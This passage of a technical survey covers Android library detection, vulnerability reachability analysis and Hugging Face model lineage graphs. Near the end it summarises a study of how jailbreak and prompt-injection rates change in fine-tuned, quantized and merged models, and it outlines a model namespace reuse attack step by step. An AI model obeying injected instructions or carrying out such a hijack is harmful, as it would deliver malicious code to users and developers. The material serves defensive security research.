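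Published scores for version detection also depend on how researchers count wrong answers. Suppose an app contains version 2.6 of Gson, a library for reading data files, and a tool reports 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. *Version-level Third-Party Library Detection in Android Applications via Class Structural Similarity* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an earlier evaluation counted this as one correct answer and ignored the other two, so a tool could score well by listing every version. The paper counts one correct answer and two wrong ones. Under this rule, the F1 score of LibScan, a tool from 2023, fell from 95.0% to 76.0% on obfuscated apps.

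Their own tool, SAD, relies on the structure around each class. It builds a graph whose arrows show when one class inherits from another or implements its interface. Over several rounds, SAD combines the description of each class with those of the classes it depends on, so two classes look alike only if the classes around them do too. It then checks whether the methods of both classes do similar things to the data those classes store. Among several versions of a library, SAD picks the one with the best score, breaking ties first by the number of confident class matches and then by text left in the code.

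SAD reached an F1 score of 97.6% for libraries and 84.8% for versions on obfuscated apps. But the reference database held only about two versions of each library, so the right version was fairly easy to guess. On a set of apps built with Google's compilers, most of them shrunk, SAD scored 66.0% for libraries and 49.3% for versions, and other tools did better.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well each tool separated library code from developer code by checking which classes it assigned to the library. In 20 cases where all the tools had correctly reported the library, SAD found 91.7% of the library's classes in the app and LibScan found 72.9%. An analyst who used LibScan to remove library code would have left more than a quarter of those classes in the part labelled as developer code.

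### Results on realistically built apps

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Research on Third-Party Libraries in Android Apps*, reviewed 74 papers and named deleted code, flattened packages and version identification as the weak points of existing tools. Pan and colleagues' study suggests that newer tools had not solved these problems.

They tested the tools on different apps from those in their survey of obfuscation. They compiled open-source apps in three ways, which gave 535 plain builds, 495 obfuscated ones, and 484 that were both obfuscated and optimised. The tools, at their default thresholds, had to find 100 popular libraries, in 1,308 versions. The correct answers came from the build process and included transitive dependencies. LibScout's additional mode, which compares only package names, is listed separately here. The results are F1 scores in per cent.

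| Tool | Libraries, plain | Libraries, obfuscated | Libraries, obfuscated and optimised | Versions, plain | Versions, obfuscated and optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibScout, names only | 80.21 | 45.95 | 45.62 | – | – |
| LibScout | 77.14 | 6.46 | 5.45 | 35.04 | 4.35 |
| LibHunter | 24.58 | 23.95 | 24.06 | 2.62 | 2.57 |
| LibScan | 38.20 | 8.35 | 5.66 | 12.14 | 4.40 |
| LibPecker | 26.77 | 5.04 | 5.22 | 4.05 | 0.62 |

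The paper summarises this as F1 below 50% for libraries and below 10% for versions. That summary overstates how well content matching works, because the score just under 50% belongs to the mode that compares names. LibHunter, the best tool that examined code, reached an F1 of 24%. It found 80% of the libraries in the obfuscated apps, but about six in seven of its reports were wrong. Name matching found a third of the libraries, and 71% of its reports were correct, so enough names survive obfuscation to make a name list useful, though far from complete.

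The thresholds cause part of the failure. LibScan worked best with a threshold of 0.4 on plain apps and 0.1 on obfuscated ones, and tuning raised its score on plain apps from 38.2% to 63.6%. The tools can therefore do better than their default scores suggest, but to choose the right threshold, a user would first have to find out how somebody else had built the app.

Differences in compilation make library code harder to match even without obfuscation. Library makers publish Java bytecode, which a detection tool converts into Android's format before comparing it with the app. The app's developer may have used a different compiler or different settings, which produce different instructions from the same source. Some libraries written in Kotlin, another language for Android apps, contain only metadata, so the tool has no code to match.

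Running time also varies between tools. LibScout took under two minutes to compare 100 apps with 500 libraries, and LibPecker took 28 hours. LibScout prepares its description of each library in advance, while LibPecker extracts the features again for every pair of app and library.

F1 scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* ran ten tools on 946 apps. LibPecker had the highest F1 score, 60.15%, but it chose only from a shortlist that contained all the correct libraries. Tools that searched the full database of 13,717 libraries scored at most 28.31%.

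The most recent results are better. Fan and colleagues' tool, LibFan, uses a language model for code. They trained it to ignore the differences R8 introduces by giving it pairs of versions of the same method, one from before R8 processed it and one from after. To cope with shrinking, LibFan divides each library into parts that serve one purpose, and scores only the part that matches best. If an app keeps all of a library's code for sending requests and loses the rest, that part can still score close to 1.

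With R8 at its strongest settings, LibFan scored 81.3% for identifying libraries and 47.6% for identifying versions, while LibHunter, with tuned thresholds, scored 49.3% and 35.1%. Recognising a shrunken library now works fairly well on open-source apps, but identifying its version remains unreliable, since only 39% of LibFan's reports gave the right one.

### Code copied without a declaration

Developers can also add a library without declaring it, by putting a compiled file in the project folder or by importing the source code, which they may then change. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* counted 5,736 local .jar files, the usual format for compiled Java libraries, about one per project. It also found 1,373 native libraries, which contain machine code. Few detection studies cover native libraries, according to Zhan and colleagues. Local copies often carry no version information,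 so a manifest is little help in tracking them.

A complete .jar file poses no special problem for content matching because all its classes are present, but fragments are harder to detect. Suppose the online shop's developer copies three of a library's 100 classes into com.parcelshop.app, which then has 60 classes. A name list labels all 60 as developer code. LibID's score would be 3/60 = 0.05, and the three classes also fall short of its 10% condition. To find them, a tool would have to report matches between single classes or methods, however little of the library is present.

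That produces more false matches, because short methods often look alike. Fan and colleagues show two methods that do different things, one from a web-page parser and one from an HTTP library, but whose sets of opcodes are 87.5% similar. Even a true match doesn't show who copied from whom, and both projects may have taken the code from a third. A version number also means less for copied code, because the code may still match the vulnerable release best after the shop's developer has repaired a flaw in the copy.

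Most of these methods need a reference copy of the library to compare the app with, preferably one of every version. LibD can use other apps instead, but it then needs at least ten copies of the library, and it can name the library only if some of those copies still have their original package names. All the methods also need features that change little between the published library and the finished app, and comparing the weights of two AI models requires similarly stable features. Identifying the version requires these same features to differ between releases, so a tool can become better at recognising a library while remaining poor at identifying its version.

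## Tracing whether an application calls vulnerable library code

Once an analyst has identified an application's libraries and their versions, a scanner can look them up in a database of known vulnerabilities. Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) point out in *VEX-Bench* that scanners such as GitHub's Dependabot rely mainly on names and versions, so these scanners raise an alert whenever a vulnerable release is present, even if the application never uses the faulty part. To check whether the application uses that part, an analyser needs a call graph, in which each node is a function and each arrow means that one function may call another. The graph has to cross package boundaries, from the developer's code into a library and then into that library's own dependencies.

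### One application, two answers

Suppose the online shop's application makes its invoices with a library called reports, which uses another library, archive, to handle compressed files. All three packages are invented. Version 1.4 of archive has a vulnerability in its extract function.

```
Packages:    shop ──> reports ──> archive 1.4

Functions:   shop.main ──> shop.invoice ──> reports.to_pdf ──> archive.compress

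             reports.load_zip ──> archive.extract  (vulnerable)
```

At the package level, a path leads from shop to archive 1.4, so a scanner raises an alert. At the function level, the analyser starts at shop.main and follows every arrow. It reaches archive.compress but not archive.extract, because nothing in the shop's code leads to reports.load_zip. It therefore reports the vulnerability as not reachable.

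That answer can change while the lockfile stays the same. If the developer adds a feature that imports orders through `reports.load_zip`, the vulnerable function becomes reachable. The answer also depends on where the search starts. An analyst who examines `reports` alone must assume that somebody may call any of its public functions, including `load_zip`, and will conclude that `reports` is affected.

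### Three million package versions

Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, compared the two levels across much of the Maven ecosystem. They collected about 3 million package versions, released between September 2021 and September 2022, and 1,306 security reports. Since such reports often don't name the faulty function, the researchers worked it out from the repair:

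1. Follow the links in the report to the commit (a recorded change to the source code) that fixed the fault.
2. Find the methods that contain the lines this commit changed.
3. Mark those methods as vulnerable in every affected version that also contains them.
4. Build a call graph of each package with all its dependencies, and search for a path from the package's own methods to a marked one.

They built the graphs with OPAL, a framework for analysing Java programs, and treated every non-private method as a possible starting point. The job took about two months on a server with two 64-core processors. The table gives the number of package versions flagged. The numbers in the lower row are converted from rounded powers of ten.

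| Level of analysis | Direct dependencies only | All dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Package | 369,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Method | about 7,600 | about 14,100 |

With all dependencies included, package-level analysis flagged 40% of the versions and method-level analysis flagged less than 0.5%. Only 1.2% of the versions flagged by package-level analysis had a path to vulnerable code.

Vulnerabilities also rank differently at the two levels. A flaw in netty-codec-http, a networking library, was present among the dependencies of 142,177 versions, but only 90 of them had a path to it. A flaw in the XML library dom4j was present in 47,820 and reachable from 1,438. Ranking the two by the number of packages that depend on them would put the netty-codec-http flaw first, even though more versions could reach the dom4j flaw.

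Mir and colleagues call the versions in the lower row "actually affected", which is too strong because their search ignores the conditions under which a call happens, so some of the paths may never run. Maven also hosts mostly libraries, and a path from a library's public method matters only if an application uses that method. The method-level count may also be too low, because OPAL misses some calls and a vulnerability whose fix the researchers couldn't locate could count only at the package level. Still, these omissions would have to be very large to close an 84-fold gap.

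The computation needed to build such graphs is a practical obstacle. Stopping at the third level of dependencies would have reduced it and still found 94% of the versions with a path. *From Noise to Signal* describes VulTracer, a tool for npm that instead builds a graph for each package separately and then joins the graphs. VulTracer removed 94% of the false positives of npm's own scanner.

### Alerts that people checked by hand

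Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, read the source code behind 113 alerts in 16 open-source projects and confirmed nine as real. When they kept only alerts whose vulnerable functions the project used, 42 remained, including all nine real ones. Ten of the false alarms came from one old release of activesupport, a large general-purpose Ruby library. Most of these concerned attacks over HTTP, and the project had never loaded the affected modules.

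In Shi and colleagues' collection of 75 alerts from Java, Go and Python projects, experts judged that 22 affected the project. In 38 cases the vulnerable code was not reachable, and in the other 15 something else prevented the attack, such as the configuration. A tool that removed exactly those 38 alerts would leave 37, of which 15 would still be false alarms. *SCARVA* (2026) gives an example from the database MongoDB, which contains a vulnerable copy of the compression library Brotli. A path leads to the vulnerable code, but MongoDB's default configuration never selects it.

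An AI agent can read configuration files as well as code, so it can in principle take such conditions into account. Shi and colleagues tested nine models on the 75 alerts. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 (both since replaced by newer models), reached F1 scores of about 80% for deciding whether a project was affected. GPT-5.5 had the higher precision but missed 27% of the affected projects, a serious weakness in a tool used to dismiss alerts without human review.

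### Running the path to prove it

A path in a call graph shows only that code might run. *FIKA* (Gamage, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that tries to prove the code can run. The tool finds a path from one of a project's public methods to a place where the project calls a library. If the project's own tests don't already run that call, a language model writes a short program to trigger it. FIKA runs the program, checks whether execution reached the call, and sends any errors back to the model so it can try again.

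The researchers compared FIKA with Semgrep, a scanner that uses hand-written rules, on 13 modules from Java projects. Some of Semgrep's rules describe what a call to the vulnerable function looks like, while others check only whether the library is present.

| Semgrep's verdict | Vulnerabilities | FIKA found a static path |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable, from a code pattern | 16 | 15 |
| Reachable, from the library's presence | 26 | 12 |
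| Undetermined | 135 | 31 |

Existing tests already ran the relevant calls for 14 of the 58 vulnerabilities with a static path, and FIKA ran them for 43 of the other 44, so nearly all the static paths could be executed. Jazzer, which runs code on large numbers of generated inputs, reached 36 in the same time.

But not all of them led to a vulnerable function, because where Semgrep had no code pattern, FIKA accepted a call to any method of the vulnerable library. For the lower two rows, the result shows only that the project can run some of the library's code, not that it can trigger the fault. FIKA also leaves out calls from one library to another, so it would miss the path through reports.load_zip to archive.extract.

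### Missed calls and false calls

A call graph can be missing an arrow, which can hide a real path, or have an extra one, which can create a path that no run of the program could take.

| Cause | Why the graph is wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | The program chooses a class or function by name while it runs | Missed path |
| Dynamic loading | The code arrives after the analysis | Missed path |
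| Native code | The call passes through machine code that a Java analyser doesn't read | Missed path |
| Functions passed as values | The call site doesn't name the function it will run | Missed path |
| Over-approximated virtual calls | The analyser links one call to every method that might answer it | False path |
| Ignored conditions | The path needs a setting or input that never occurs | False path |

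The target of a virtual call depends on the kind of object involved. For example, message.send() runs one method if the message is an email and another if it is a text message. Class hierarchy analysis, the simplest way to handle this, uses only the declared type and draws an arrow to the send method of every kind of message. If the program creates only emails, the arrow to the text-message method is false, and so is every path that depends on it.

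More selective methods ignore classes if the program never seems to create objects from them, or trace which objects can reach each call. These methods remove false arrows but may also remove real ones, for instance when the program creates an object by reflection. Mir and colleagues and FIKA's developers both chose class hierarchy analysis because they preferred false alarms to missed paths.

That choice does not solve reflection. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives an example in which a Java program stores the class name "Target" in a variable, creates an object from that name and calls the object's hello method. A person can see the call at once, but OPAL misses it because it resolves such names only when they appear as constants.

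The researchers compared graphs from OPAL and two other Java frameworks, WALA and Soot, with records of what programs did when they ran. They collected 1,459 calls that had happened but were missing from the graphs. Besides reflection, the causes included native methods and exceptions that Java raises by itself. Soot's maintainers fixed three of the reported gaps. WALA's maintainers replied that one gap was a deliberate trade-off, so not every missing call is a bug that maintainers intend to fix.

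A single missing arrow in the call graph can make many functions look unreachable, because it also cuts off the functions further down. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested this on asciinema, a Python program that records terminal sessions. Their pipeline, built on the code analyser Joern, classed 123 of the program's 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those executed when they ran it. Asciinema stores the class for each of its commands as a value and calls it later, and Joern did not follow that step. Restoring four missing arrows made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

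The pipeline had also dismissed five possible security faults in asciinema, all in functions that ran. In a second program, Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions marked "unreachable" ran. The researchers chose two programs in which Joern's graph disagreed with a handmade one, so these rates are not typical of Python. Static graphs had less extreme but still poor results in the broader measurements the researchers cite, containing 49% of the calls observed in 39 Python projects and a median of 88% across 31 Java programs.

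Joern also made the opposite error. In one small test, it linked a call to every method with a matching name, including one in a class that the program never passed to that call.

On Android, tools whose call graphs cover more code can fail on more apps. *Where Call Graphs Fall Short* (Islam and Guan, 2026) recorded which security-sensitive methods apps called as they ran, then looked for those methods in the graphs of five tools. On the 261 apps that allowed a comparison of all five, the median share found was 95.6% for Gator, which uses class hierarchy analysis, and 36.8% for FlowDroid, which uses a more selective analysis. Gator's median graph had about 1.67 million arrows. Gator produced a graph for only 733 of 1,055 apps, mostly because it ran out of memory, while FlowDroid produced one for 997. The shares count methods that appear anywhere in a graph, so even Gator's high share doesn't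 show that its graphs contain the right paths to them.

A call path from the application to vulnerable library code gives an analyst something to check, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the application is safe. Analysts can reasonably use reachability to decide which alerts to handle first, but deleting every alert without a path is much riskier, especially for programs that choose which functions to call at run time.

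### Faults with an address

All of this works because people can usually locate a software fault in a specific function of a specific library version. Analysts can then search the call graph for that function, and the library's maintainers know which lines to repair. The fault is in the same place in every application that includes that version, so one person's diagnosis applies to all of them.

*Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (2026) traces the 2021 Log4j vulnerability, which affected a very widely used Java logging library, to the method JndiLookup.lookup(). A given application either calls that method or does not, even when a tool fails to determine which. The inventory tools tested in the paper could show that the library was present, but they produced no call graph to show whether anything called the method.

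Vulnerability databases often don't identify the affected functions. According to Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, the database for the Go language lists them in machine-readable form, while the main general databases mostly mention them in prose, if at all. With Go's data, the researchers could automatically check whether projects called the affected functions, which reduced 121 alerts in 12 projects to 31. For other languages, an analyst usually has to identify the functions by reading the advisory or by examining the code changed in the fix, as Mir and colleagues did. The second approach can flag too many functions, because a commit that fixes a vulnerability may also change unrelated ones.

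Some faults can't be traced to a single function. An unsafe default setting may affect a whole library, and two functions may be harmless separately but dangerous together. In such cases the analyst has no clear target to search for in the call graph, but can usually still identify the affected versions and fall back on the package-level alert.

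## The dependency graph of published AI models

The large graphs that show how published AI models descend from one another rely on voluntary entries in model cards. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face can name its base model in the card's base-model field, but the model runs just as well if they leave the field empty. In contrast, if a software manifest leaves out a library that a program needs, the program usually fails and its developer adds the missing line.

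Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, collected the card metadata of every public model on Hugging Face on 25 June 2025, 1,817,398 models in all. They recorded each declared link as a triple:

(base model, derived model, operation)

The operation is fine-tuning, merging or quantization, because the researchers counted adapters as fine-tunes. The online shop's support assistant would add two links to this graph (the names are invented):

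```
laboratory/base-7b ──fine-tune──> company/support-7b ──adapter──> contractor/shop-replies
```

### What a link between two models means

These arrows run from the base model to the derived one, as in an earlier graph of 760,460 models in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024). Arrows in package graphs usually run the other way, from a package to the one it depends on. A package link also represents a continuing need, while a lineage link records a single past event, the derivation of one model from another.

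| Event | Package link ("uses") | Lineage link ("produced from") |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the source | New installations fail | A fine-tune still runs, but a separate adapter needs a saved copy of its base |
| The maintainer repairs the source | The application's developer upgrades | The derived model keeps its old weights |
| Nobody declares the link | The program usually fails | Nothing fails, unless the derived model is an adapter |

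The second row matters most for security. When urllib3's maintainers fixed their library, developers could get the fix by changing a version number. But if the laboratory corrects base-7b, the company's fine-tune still contains numbers computed from the old weights, so the company would have to repeat its training to get the fix.

### How large the graph is

| Models | Number | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
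| With a declared relation | 566,022 | 1.5 billion |
| – of these, base models | 49,648 | 1.4 billion |
| – of these, derived models | 540,838 | 270 million |
| Without a declared relation | 1,251,376 | 250 million |

The two middle rows overlap, because 24,464 models are both derived from one model and the base of another. Models with a declared relation make up 31% of the models on the site and 88% of its downloads, and base models account for most of those downloads.

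However, download counts only roughly measure how much a model is used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found that automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads the small model OPT-125M for its automated tests. The 88% therefore partly reflects automated downloads.

Chen and colleagues count 427,475 fine-tunes (79.0%), 100,564 quantizations (18.6%) and 12,799 merges (2.4%) among the derived models. These add up to 540,838, which the paper also gives as the number of relations. The number of models and the number of relations can't be equal if merges have several parents, and one model has 65. The figure fits a count of models. If every merge names at least two parents, there should be at least 553,637 relations.

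Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the most direct descendants, with 32,497. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, came next with 32,173. Chen and colleagues define a cluster as a base model with no declared parent, together with all its descendants. Of the 25,184 clusters, 80% had five models or fewer, and 117 had more than 1,000.

### Long chains and wide families

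A chain is a path from an original base model to a model with no descendants. Chen and colleagues found 1,008,871 chains with an average length of 6. Merging multiplies chains, so these numbers don't support their conclusion that most models have a long sequence of ancestors. If a model is merged from two parents, and each parent was merged from two others, four chains end at that model. After ten such rounds, there would be 1,024. Merges are 2.4% of derived models, yet merging is the most common operation in 48.5% of the chains.

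The cluster sizes suggest a flatter graph. Qwen1.5-0.5B's cluster contains 32,554 models, so all but a few dozen of its descendants come directly from it. An analyst who picks a descendant at random will nearly always reach the original base in one step.

The longest dependency chain has 40 steps, from Command R, a language model by Cohere, to a model called command-r-1-layer. The model cards label every step as fine-tuning, but the final model's name suggests that somebody removed layers from the network rather than training it 40 times. Hugging Face has no label for removing layers.

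A long chain also means many suppliers. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize, adapt or repackage other people's models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, a group that republishes models in quantized form, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, ahead of the AI company DeepSeek at 9.6%. A developer who uses a quantized copy has at least two suppliers: the group that converted the weights and the laboratory that trained them.

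### When a base model disappears

Chen and colleagues also took weekly snapshots of the site from 12 March to 2 July 2025. In an average week, people added 27,311 models and deleted 6,190. Only 127 of the deleted models were bases, but 299 others came directly from them. The deletions broke 1,440 chains and left 528 models further down the chains untraceable because part of their recorded ancestry was gone.

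An untraceable model may still work, but a separate adapter can't run unless its user has kept a copy of the base model. Because the study counts adapters as fine-tunes, it can't show how many of the 299 models became unusable. The paper advises developers to keep local copies of important base models where the licence allows.

### How many links are missing

To test how reliable the declarations are, Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 378 models from the most downloaded 10% of text-generation models. Two researchers compared each model card with the model's official documentation and code repository, and a third settled disagreements.

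| | Declaration correct | Declaration wrong | Derived, but no declaration | No declaration found missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 172 | 5 | 79 | 122 |

The declarations have a precision of 172 / (172 + 5) = 97.2% and a recall of 172 / (172 + 79) = 68.5%.

A declared base is therefore good evidence, but an empty field is only weak evidence that a model has no base. Of the 201 models without a declaration, 79 (39%) did have a base. One was Google's gemma-2b-it, whose card didn't link to the model it was fine-tuned from.

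The five wrong entries may still name the right base model. All were labelled as fine-tunes, but in the paper's example, someone had only converted a Qwen model to another file format. Hugging Face has no label for conversion, so the uploader had to choose a wrong label or none.

The measured recall is probably too high for the site as a whole, because popular models tend to have better documentation and the reviewers could find only ancestors that someone had mentioned publicly. Longpre and colleagues also found the metadata incomplete, and paid annotators to record the origins of 2,875 heavily downloaded models. Comparing models' weights can recover some undeclared links.

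A dependency graph can also miss that models belong to the same series. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) presents a graph of 1.86 million models and notes that developers often publish each size of a model as a separate base. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are therefore in different families in the graph, even though one company released them as a series.

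Names also make base models hard to identify. Hugging Face gives each model a permanent identifier, but Stalnaker and colleagues found no card that used one to refer to a base model. Cards use readable names, which owners can change, and 596 models had changed names. In 16,477 cases the card gave the model's name without its owner. "roberta-base" most likely means the well-known model from Facebook, but 39 other models had the same name. More than 5,600 models were called "ppo-LunarLander-v2", so that name alone doesn't show which one is the base.

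### What relatives have in common

Laufer and colleagues tested whether models in the same family resemble each other. They compared metadata such as the task, language, licence and tags, and turned each model's entry into a list of numbers, one for each common term. A number is higher if the term occurs often in that entry and rarely in others. The similarity of models a and b is

sim(a, b) = (v_a · v_b) / (‖v_a‖ ‖v_b‖)

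where v_a and v_b are their lists. The result is 0 if the entries share no terms and 1 if they contain the same terms in the same proportions.

Related models were much more alike than random pairs, and two fine-tunes of the same base were usually more similar to each other than to the base. Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to change models in the same direction. Part of the effect may come from the model cards, since the cards of both fine-tunes have a tag naming their base, which the base's card lacks. The comparison uses descriptions of the models, so it doesn't show that their weights or behaviour are alike.

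Licences often change between a base model and the models derived from it. In about 48,000 of 320,065 parent-child pairs (14.98%), the derived model had a different licence from its base. Most changes were from restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the Gemma terms, but the permissive licences don't include this requirement.

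Not every such change breaks the original terms. Stalnaker and colleagues call these changes "differences" rather than violations, because some of the licences may be compatible and lawyers have not settled how older licences apply to models. A developer still has to check the terms of each ancestor, not just the derived model's licence label. Derived models also have less documentation. Their model cards are on average about half as long as their parents', and around 30% include a statement that software generated them.

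### Whether weaknesses pass from base to derived model

Chen and colleagues tested 105 declared links for three weaknesses. Hallucination here means a summary that is unfaithful to a news article. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content it should refuse, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that the model processes. They used 10,000 articles, 520 harmful requests and 4,900 injection cases, and calculated for each link

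Δ = failure rate of derived model − failure rate of base model

Of the 105 links, 75 were fine-tunes, 12 were quantizations, and 18 connected eight merged models to their parents. The table gives the median change for the fine-tunes.

| Kind of fine-tuning | Links | Hallucination | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained on labelled examples | 19 | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.22 |
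| Few weights trained, as in an adapter | 16 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 |

A change of +0.22 means 22 more attacks in every 100 succeeded. According to the paper, full fine-tuning amplifies risks, while training few weights preserves them. The prompt injection results in the table support this, but the other two medians in the first row fell slightly. Jailbreak results varied widely, from a drop of 0.15 to a rise of 0.36. The hallucination column needs extra caution because the paper's formula counts faithful summaries, although its text treats a higher rate as worse. This is probably an error in the formula.

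The comparison doesn't isolate the method of fine-tuning either, because the 19 and 16 links also involve different base models and training data, which could explain the gap. A model trained to follow instructions more closely may also follow injected ones more closely, regardless of which weights its developer changed.

To test quantization, the researchers compared four base models with their 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit versions. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions mostly scored about the same as the base models. At 2 bits, hallucination rose in most cases, especially for the two smallest models, while jailbreaks and prompt injections often became less successful. This drop in successful attacks may not mean that the models are safer, since a badly damaged model may be unable to carry out a harmful request. The paper's introduction states that jailbreaks increased at 2 bits, which contradicts its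 results.

The eight merged models usually scored close to one of their parents rather than near the average. One had almost the same hallucination rate as its worst parent, while two others were closer to their best. Testing only one parent is therefore a poor way to predict a merged model's score.

The sample is small and far from random. Chen and colleagues chose heavily downloaded models and excluded those without a prompt template, which specifies how to format a model's input. They tested single links, plus six longer chains that mostly showed the same patterns. They report no comparison with pairs of unrelated models. Two models can have similar failure rates because they are similar in size or age, so a Δ near zero doesn't prove that the derived model inherited a weakness.

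A lineage link is less informative than a package link when someone discovers a fault. A fault in a library function is present in every unmodified copy, but models derived from an easily jailbroken base model may not share its weakness, so the graph only shows which models are worth testing individually.

### How applications name their models

The link from an application to a model means "uses", as a package link does, but developers seldom declare it in a manifest. A Python program typically loads a model with a single call:

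```
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("company/support-7b")
```

The function comes from transformers, a library that Hugging Face maintains. The shop's manifest would list transformers, which the package manager has to install, but not the model. A tool that reads only manifests could therefore show that the application probably uses some model, but not which one.

In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 401 popular open-source projects whose main functions rely on pretrained models. They searched for the models' names in the source code, configuration files and README, the text file that introduces a project.

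| Where the project names its models | Projects |
|---|---|
| Only in the source code | 236 (58.9%) |
| Some of them also outside the code | 80 (20.0%) |
| All of them also outside the code | 85 (21.2%) |

A tool could automatically read even less than the last row suggests, because 62 of those 85 projects named the models only in documentation, which is written for people. Only 23 named them in a configuration file, and these files rarely stated which site the model came from. Among projects with several models, 13.5% named every model outside the code, compared with 29.5% of projects with one model.

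Static analysis can recover many of the names by looking for loading calls, though how many depends on how the developer wrote each call.

| What the call contains | What an analyser can recover |
|---|---|
| The name itself, in quotation marks | The name |
| A variable set earlier in the code | The name, if the tool follows variables |
| A variable with a different value in each branch of a condition | All the candidates, but not which one will run |
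| A value from a configuration file | The name, if the tool also reads that file |
| A value the user types when starting the program | Only that the program loads some model |

The case in the third row is common. Of the 401 projects, 149 included models that could replace one another. Yasmin and colleagues used an existing dataset that recorded only names written directly in the call, so they searched the nearby code and configuration files by hand for the rest. The case in the last row resembles reflection in Java, where an analyser can find the call but not its target.

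In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) automated more of this work. They searched GitHub for 355 signatures they had compiled from 26 Python libraries. Each signature consists of an import and a loading function. After they removed inactive, unpopular and educational projects, 56,462 files in 10,260 projects remained.

A text search like this also finds calls that don't load a model for the application. In a hand-checked sample of 383 files, 73 (19%) were false matches. Some were in comments, demonstration code or copies of other people's packages. Others were calls to unrelated functions with the same name as a model-loading function. For example, the language library spaCy has a load function, but so does json, a module for reading data files.

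The researchers therefore parsed the code and tracked variables, including those set in conditions. Compared with an earlier tool, their method cut false matches by 52% and raised the number of files correctly found by 64%. They measured this on the same 383 files they had used to find the earlier tool's weaknesses, so the method may perform worse on new code.

The analysis ultimately identified 3,018 models, loaded by 15,599 files. If the hand-checked sample is typical, about 46,000 of the 56,462 files actually load a model, so the analysis identified a public model for only about a third of them. Model names supplied at run time, locally stored models and private models probably explain much of the gap. Both studies also exclude models that an application reaches through a company's hosted API, since the application loads no model file.

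### Which version an application uses

A model's files can change while its name stays the same. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which keeps every past version, and a developer can request a particular one with the revision parameter:

```
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("company/support-7b", revision="4f1c2a9...")
```

Without this parameter, the function fetches the current default version. Yasmin and colleagues found that only 47 of the 401 projects (12%) specified a version for a model, and all 47 did so in the source code. For the other projects, the model's name alone doesn't identify which weights a user received on a given day.

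Model owners rarely announce changes in a form that tools can read. Chen and colleagues found substantive updates to 145,445 models, but only 1,899 model cards on all of Hugging Face used the field that points to a newer version. An owner's code and published model can also get out of sync. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) studied 325 groups of models that had both a GitHub code repository and Hugging Face pages. Changes on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face after 15.82 days on average, and some never appeared there. This delay is approximate because the study matched changes by type and time rather than by content.

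Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared how often applications change their models and their libraries. They examined 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 projects and counted the loading calls for each model m:

Δ(m) = calls in the new release − calls in the old release

A positive number indicates an addition, and a negative number indicates a removal. A change counted as a replacement when one model took another's place in the same file and commit, and a manual check confirmed that the swap was intentional.

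| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Release pairs with a change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Version updates | not counted | 38.9% |

The paper concludes that models change about three times less often than libraries. But version updates are the most common kind of library change, and the method has no category for version updates to models. If an application switches to a newer revision of the same model, or the owner replaces the weights under the same name, the method doesn't count it as a change. The figures show that developers seldom switch to a different model, but not that the models in their applications stay the same.

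The high share of additions is more informative, although a second call to a model already in use also counts as an addition. Among projects whose use of models grew, the typical number of loading calls doubled. Developers gave a reason for 328 of the changes, and 107 of those reasons concerned testing or evaluation. An inventory therefore needs to record where each call is, because a model that only the tests load isn't part of the product customers receive.

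### Names that change hands

A readable name can also come to refer to somebody else's model. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse*, by the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack that exploits this. It works as follows:

1. A model's owner deletes their Hugging Face account, which frees the account name.
2. An attacker registers that name and uploads a harmful model under the old model's name.
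3. An application that still asks for the old owner and model receives the attacker's files.

The attack can also work when a model has moved to a new owner. Hugging Face normally redirects requests for the old name to the new one. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*, the redirect stops once an attacker re-registers the old account and uploads a model with the same name. The application's download still succeeds, so its developer has little reason to suspect anything.

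Unit 42's researchers re-registered some abandoned names to show that an attacker could use them to run malicious code. They also found models with deleted owners in Google's and Microsoft's cloud model catalogues, and references to such models in popular open-source projects. Google has since begun checking daily for deleted owners, but Unit 42 warns that any organisation that fetches models by name alone is still at risk.

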